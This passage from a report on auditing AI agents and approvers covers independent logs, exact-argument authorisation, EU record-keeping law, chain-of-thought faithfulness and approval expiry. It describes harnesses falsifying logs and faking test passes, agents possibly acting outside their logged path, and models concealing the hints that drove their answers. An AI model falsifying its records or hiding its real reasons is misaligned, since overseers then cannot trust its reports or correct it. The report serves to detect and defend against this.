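- the records needed, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The firm then makes a narrower claim, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends the email. One approval may cover several documents for the same recipient.

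An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim that every email the agent sent complied with the policy. The claim is contradicted if the records prove that one email broke the policy. It is supported only if every email complied and the auditor has evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, as when the agent sent 1,000 emails and the records show only that 999 complied, and the auditor says which record is missing.

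Under the third verdict, a firm could benefit from losing its logs, since the missing records might have contradicted the claim. Zhao proposes reporting the loss as a separate record-keeping fault. The European presumption of defect, covered in the section on liability, is harsher on a company that fails to produce evidence it has.

### Two emails

Zhao invented the case for teaching, so it provides no data, but it shows how the method works. The agent keeps its own log. An authorization server issues permissions, called grants, and logs who approved them. A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs what it delivers. Here is what the three logs contain for two emails sent in the same week.

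| Record | Email tx-19 | Email tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names grant g-5531, the recipient and the attachment's hash | Contains a confirmation click in the agent's chat window, but no grant |
| Authorization server | A user approved g-5531 for the same recipient and hash at 10:02:11 | No grant that covers the email |
| Mail gateway | Delivered to that recipient at 10:02:15, with the same hash | Delivered to an outside address, with the hash in the agent's log |
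| Finding | Met the policy | Broke the policy |

For tx-19, three records by three different writers agree. For tx-23, the only sign of approval is a click recorded by the agent's software. The click may be genuine, and the user may have wanted the email sent. But the policy requires a grant, so if the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim about all of March.

That proviso applies to a third email, tx-31. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage, so nobody can tell whether a grant existed, and the verdict for that email is undecidable. The gateway also shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three, even though its signatures are all valid. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, its entry may have been dropped from the log, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

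### Three conditions

Auditors of company accounts have long dealt with missing and self-serving records. Zhao argues that AI agents make three of the auditors' usual tests harder to pass.

The first condition is an independent record of the agent's actions, kept by a system that neither the approver nor the agent controls. For example, an agent might send only emails *a* and *b* in March, both with grants, or it might also send *c* without a grant and leave it out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who has nothing else must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". The gateway's log would let the auditor decide, because it would include *c* if the agent had sent it.

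The second is authorization bound to the action's exact arguments, the details that determine its effect. For an email, these include the recipient and the attachment. For a loan, they might be the borrower, the amount and the term. A user who approved "send the report" has not necessarily approved sending this file to this address. The same problem arose in the approval-screen study. Zhao prefers having people approve a limited batch of actions through the authorization server to having them click on every action, partly because constant clicking encourages people to trust the machine.

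The third is to check completeness separately from integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if no entry is missing. Signatures and hashes can establish integrity but not completeness, because they can't reveal an event that was never recorded.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent's commands and usually write its log. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. They then made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 falsified logs passed verification by a hash chain that the harness itself had computed over the log.

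Logs also lose entries even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a popular harness, rejects a reply in which the model makes several requests at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the logs had this or a similar gap, and nothing in those logs looked wrong.

Dai and colleagues therefore kept a second log, outside the harness, of its messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers had fixed the comparison rules before those runs. In an earlier set, the rules first flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, and the researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after seeing the logs.

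The second log is more useful if it records more than the messages to the model. In 11 runs, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the messages to the model contained the same falsehood as the harness's log. But the second log also recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change every time. For an approver, the equivalent is to record the payment or delivery as well as the conversation about it.

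Dai and colleagues ran experiments on 14 short tasks and ran the outside log themselves. A company that controls both logs could falsify both. As a further check, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, and every one matched.

### What the law and the draft standards require

European law will soon require some AI approvers to keep logs, but it specifies little about what the logs must contain. Under the AI Act's record-keeping rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the required fields include the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. The article lists no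 specific fields for other uses, such as lending.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. A log of clicks does not show that overseers could do any of this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary technical logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what.

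Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed both until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The National Law Review puts credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. A system on the market by the date for its group is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A lender could install an AI approver in November 2027 and run it for years without an Article 12 log if its design didn't change significantly. The EU's consumer credit rules would still require the lender to document its assessments.

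Technical standards could fill in the missing detail, but most of the relevant ones are drafts. The draft most relevant to approvals comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its forerunner, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), applies existing login and permission standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. According to Zhao, the working group's September draft requires tamper-evident audit records and includes a warning that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But its seven minimum fields include the action requested and not the arguments, so a log could comply with the draft by recording "send email" without the recipient.

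According to Zhao, guidance from OWASP, a software security group, covers an action's recipient by asking developers to log the action's arguments. NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft on AI documentation in July and took comments until mid-September. The draft covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to later work. An approval gate is part of the system around a model, so the draft has no place to describe it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected that many serious risks come from the way a system's parts interact, according to the CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

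Individual engineers have also submitted proposals to the IETF, which anyone may do, but none of the drafts cited here is binding. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) would have the user sign the limits of the task, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions before the agent starts. An audit draft on the IETF's site calls for linking what the user intended and delegated, what somebody authorized and what the agent did. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) distinguishes the party that signed a record from the party that approved the action. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) cites at least six other drafts with overlapping record formats, so a company that adopts any one format may have to change its records later.

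### Whether to believe a model's reasons

An AI approver can write a fluent explanation of every decision, but recording these explanations is useful only if a reader knows how far to trust them. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Most of their experiments concern the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

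Researchers usually ask a model the same question with and without a hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), for example, added a line in which the user suggests an answer but says he isn't sure. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it. A 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

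Loan files contain hints too. Suppose a broker adds the comment "regular customer, should be fine", and the AI approver grants a loan it would otherwise have held. Its written reasons might cover income and spending but not the comment, and an inspector would find them sensible.

Other research is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer right. That may apply more to a long affordability calculation than to a quick judgement about whether an excuse is plausible. But the same paper cites a 2026 study in which models often kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Monitoring can also fail even when the model needs the reasoning, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026).

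That paper's grading method is useful for approval records. It distinguishes between reasoning that never mentions a hint, reasoning that mentions the hint without relying on it, and reasoning that uses the hint to justify the answer. An approver could mention the broker's comment without admitting that it tipped the decision, and a reviewer who only searched for the word "broker" would wrongly count that as full disclosure.

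*CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that led models to name the hint more often. In its examples, a model trained this way and one trained by another method both answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it. The only difference was that the first named the hint. Naming the hint didn't prevent the mistake, but it would have given a reviewer a much better chance of catching it.

A decision can be right even if its explanation is unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers, though less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty. A lender therefore can't find its bad loans just by looking for unfaithful explanations.

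If the approver saves a written reason before acting, the record proves what reason it gave at the time, and nobody can substitute a better one at a hearing. A reader can also check the facts in it. If the reason is that a payslip confirms an income of $4,000, and the payslip shows $1,900, the reason is false regardless of how the model reached its decision. But a written reason can't prove that the facts it states caused the approval.

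A lender can test whether a stated reason affected the decision if it has kept the inputs and the model's version. It changes one fact in a copy of the file, runs the approver on it 20 times, and compares the results with 20 runs on the original. If the approver grants the loan about as often at $1,900 a month as at $4,000, income was not the reason, even if every explanation cites it. The test takes little effort with an AI system but is impossible with a loan officer, who would remember the file.

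### Approvals that go out of date

An approval that was right when given can be wrong by the time it is used. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied this in simulated computer systems that adjust their own settings. A controller proposes a change, an approver checks it against current conditions, and the change takes effect a little later. If the system acts every quarter of a second and the delay is two seconds, conditions can change over eight steps before the change takes effect.

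Shraga and colleagues had four language models approve changes in a simulated network of sensors. Eight steps later, 11.5% to 36.8% of the approvals were invalid, depending on the model. Some of those approvals may have been wrong from the start, so these figures don't measure expiry alone. To measure it separately, they also used a fixed rule as the approver, so that every approval was correct when given. In five simulators, between 3.4% and 24.7% of those approvals had expired after eight steps.

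Their remedy is to estimate how long each approval will last:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step.

Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, it is losing 4%, and its loss rate has recently changed by about one percentage point per step. The loss rate is six points below the limit, so the approval lasts about six steps. If the change would take effect after eight steps, the system uses a safe fallback instead. The actual formula also caps the approval's lifetime, and it averages recent changes so that one step with little change doesn't make an approval seem permanent. With this rule, expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

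An approver could eliminate expired approvals by refusing every request, so the effect on performance also matters. Shraga and colleagues measured this effect only in the sensor network, where the system scored −960 both with their rule and with no expiry at all. A fixed deadline for every approval lowered the score to −1,200. The researchers have not yet tried the rule on approvals by language models, and an abrupt change could still happen faster than the estimate allows for.

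Loans and prescriptions change over weeks instead of seconds, but the same reasoning applies. An approval for a borrower who will have $600 to spare each month can safely last longer than one for a borrower who will have $20. Australian law already sets a crude time limit by requiring lenders to make their inquiries and assessment within 90 days before the contract. Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval record what the approver checked and when, the rule for expiry or rechecking, and what happens if the approval lapses. The Lightcap publishing system needed such a rule because it accepted old approvals after the evidence behind them had changed.

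### A model approval record

The record below combines ideas from the lending and pharmacy cases, Zhao's conditions and the work on expiry. No law or standard prescribes it in this form, and nobody has tested it. The applicant is invented, but his loan amount, stated income and payslip figure match those in the opening example.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | $10,000 for a named car, 48 months at 10%, repayments of $254 a month; received 3 March, 09:14 | Application system |
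| Evidence, with source and time | Payslip for 9–22 February, uploaded by the applicant at 09:15; 90 days of bank data, direct from his bank at 09:16 | Document store and bank |
| Red flag 1 and its resolution | Stated income is $4,000 but the payslip shows $1,900. The payslip covers two weeks, and the bank data show six matching deposits two weeks apart. $1,900 × 26 ÷ 12 = $4,117 a month | AI approver |
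| Red flag 2 and its resolution | Declared spending is $2,900 a month but the bank data show $3,300. Used $3,300 | AI approver |
| Rule and version | Affordability policy 7.2: at least $300 a month left after repayments | Policy register |
| Reason | $4,117 − $3,300 − $254 = $563, which is above $300 | AI approver |
| Authority | Approver version 4.1 may grant car loans up to $15,000, under a limit the head of credit signed on 1 February. Grant 8841 covers this borrower, amount, term and contract | Authorization server |
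| Conditions | Pay the dealer directly, for this car only | AI approver |
| Expiry | 17 March, or sooner if the terms or his credit file change. After that, hold the loan and get new bank data | AI approver |
| Action | $10,000 paid to the dealer on 4 March under grant 8841 | Payment system |
| Later outcome | At 3, 12 and 24 months: missed payments, requests for relief, complaints, or "not known" | Payment and complaints systems |

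The mismatch between $4,000 and $1,900 has an innocent explanation this time. A lender that refused everyone with such a mismatch would have wrongly refused this applicant, and one that ignored it would have made a good loan by luck. In the opening case, the bank data would presumably have shown $1,900 once a month. The flag would then have stayed open, and a payment system that required a complete record would not have released the money.

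The right-hand column covers most of what Zhao's conditions require. The approver writes its own reasoning but not the bank data, the grant or the payment, so an inspector can compare the approver's account with records the approver doesn't control. The lender should save every entry down to the expiry date before it pays, and add the outcome later without changing the earlier entries.

Payment and complaints data would not show the kind of hidden hardship described in the Money3 case, so the lender, or preferably an independent researcher, should also ask a sample of borrowers how they are managing. If nobody has asked, the agent should record "not known".

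The record for a refill would use the same fields. For the woman with failing kidneys described in the liability section, the evidence would include her latest blood tests, with the hospital's name and the date. A recent hospital stay would be a red flag, which the service would have to resolve or pass to a doctor. The approval might carry a condition that she has another blood test before the next renewal. It would lapse if the hospital reported a worrying result before the pharmacist handed over the pills.

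### Cost, privacy and box-ticking

Writing such records takes a computer very little work. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents that took a median of under 1.3 milliseconds to handle an action and handled about 400 actions a second. A proof that a particular entry was in a log of 10,000 took up 448 bytes. The independent log that Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked because of how they stored it, though the minimum was 1.08 times.

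The main expense is staff time. If a company's agents made a million approvals a year and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each record, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff. Not every approval needs the full form. Brömme suggests always recording certain events, such as approvals and policy exceptions, and keeping records of others according to risk. A similar rule could determine how much to record for each approval.

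| Level of harm | Example | What to keep | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and reversible | An agent edits a draft on its user's computer | One line: action, arguments, rule version, result | A small random sample |
| Serious | A loan, a routine refill, a file sent outside the firm | The full record and an independent record | A larger random sample, and every complaint |
| Severe or irreversible | Deleting a customer database | The same, with a person's approval of the exact action beforehand | Every case |

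A rule outside the agent has to set the level, because an agent that could label its own actions "slight" could avoid recording most of them. Brömme also gives a measure of whether the required records exist, which is the number found divided by the number expected. If the payment system shows 500 loans paid out and 490 have full records, coverage is 98%. The count of 500 must come from the payment system. If the lender counted loans from the agent's own log, the other ten could be missing from both numbers, and coverage would appear to be 100%.

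Reviewers can check a random sample of files. As in the audit of export licences, if they find no errors in about 300 files, an error rate above 1% is unlikely. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours. But reviewers who only read the files can miss altered records. Dai and colleagues gave people and AI models logs, some with one entry altered. A panel of people detected 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. The best model detected 49% and wrongly suspected 5%. Software should therefore compare each record with the independent one first, leaving people to judge whether the evidence justified the answer.

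Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. A full loan record contains months of someone's spending, and a refill record contains a patient's illnesses. Zhao recommends that the independent record hold only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can see it and for how long. Different readers need different parts of the record. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a third party harmed by an action may need only the part that concerns them, the authority claimed for the action, the name of the responsible organization and a way to seek a correction. They also cite research in which staff resisted records of this kind because they felt watched.

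Deleting records early protects privacy but can destroy evidence before anyone needs it. Zhang notes that the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the loan in the opening example failed after 14 months. A lender could delete the bank statements and keep only their hashes, then use these to confirm that a copy produced later matches what it saw, but only if the borrower or his bank still has a copy. For a loan, it would be sensible to keep the records at least until the time limit for a claim has passed, and to restrict access to the raw bank data more tightly than to the rest.

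The third objection is that a long form encourages people and models to fill in the boxes without thinking. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a record alone makes somebody answerable but not accountable, because accountability requires that the answer can lead to a correction or a penalty. It proposes counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A lender could likewise count how often a red flag led to a smaller loan, a delay or a refusal. If 1,000 flags in a row ended with "resolved, approved", either the flags are useless or nobody is really investigating them. A reviewer could tell which by checking 50 of them against the bank data.

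Rosenbacke and colleagues favor judging the decision rather than its outcome, and they warn of the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A lender that punished its approvers for every default would similarly lead them to refuse riskier applicants. Reviewers should also sample refusals and holds, on the same form. Otherwise, if the system mistook an applicant's two-week payslip for a month's pay and turned them away, the only record would be a rejection letter, and the lender would never learn of the error.
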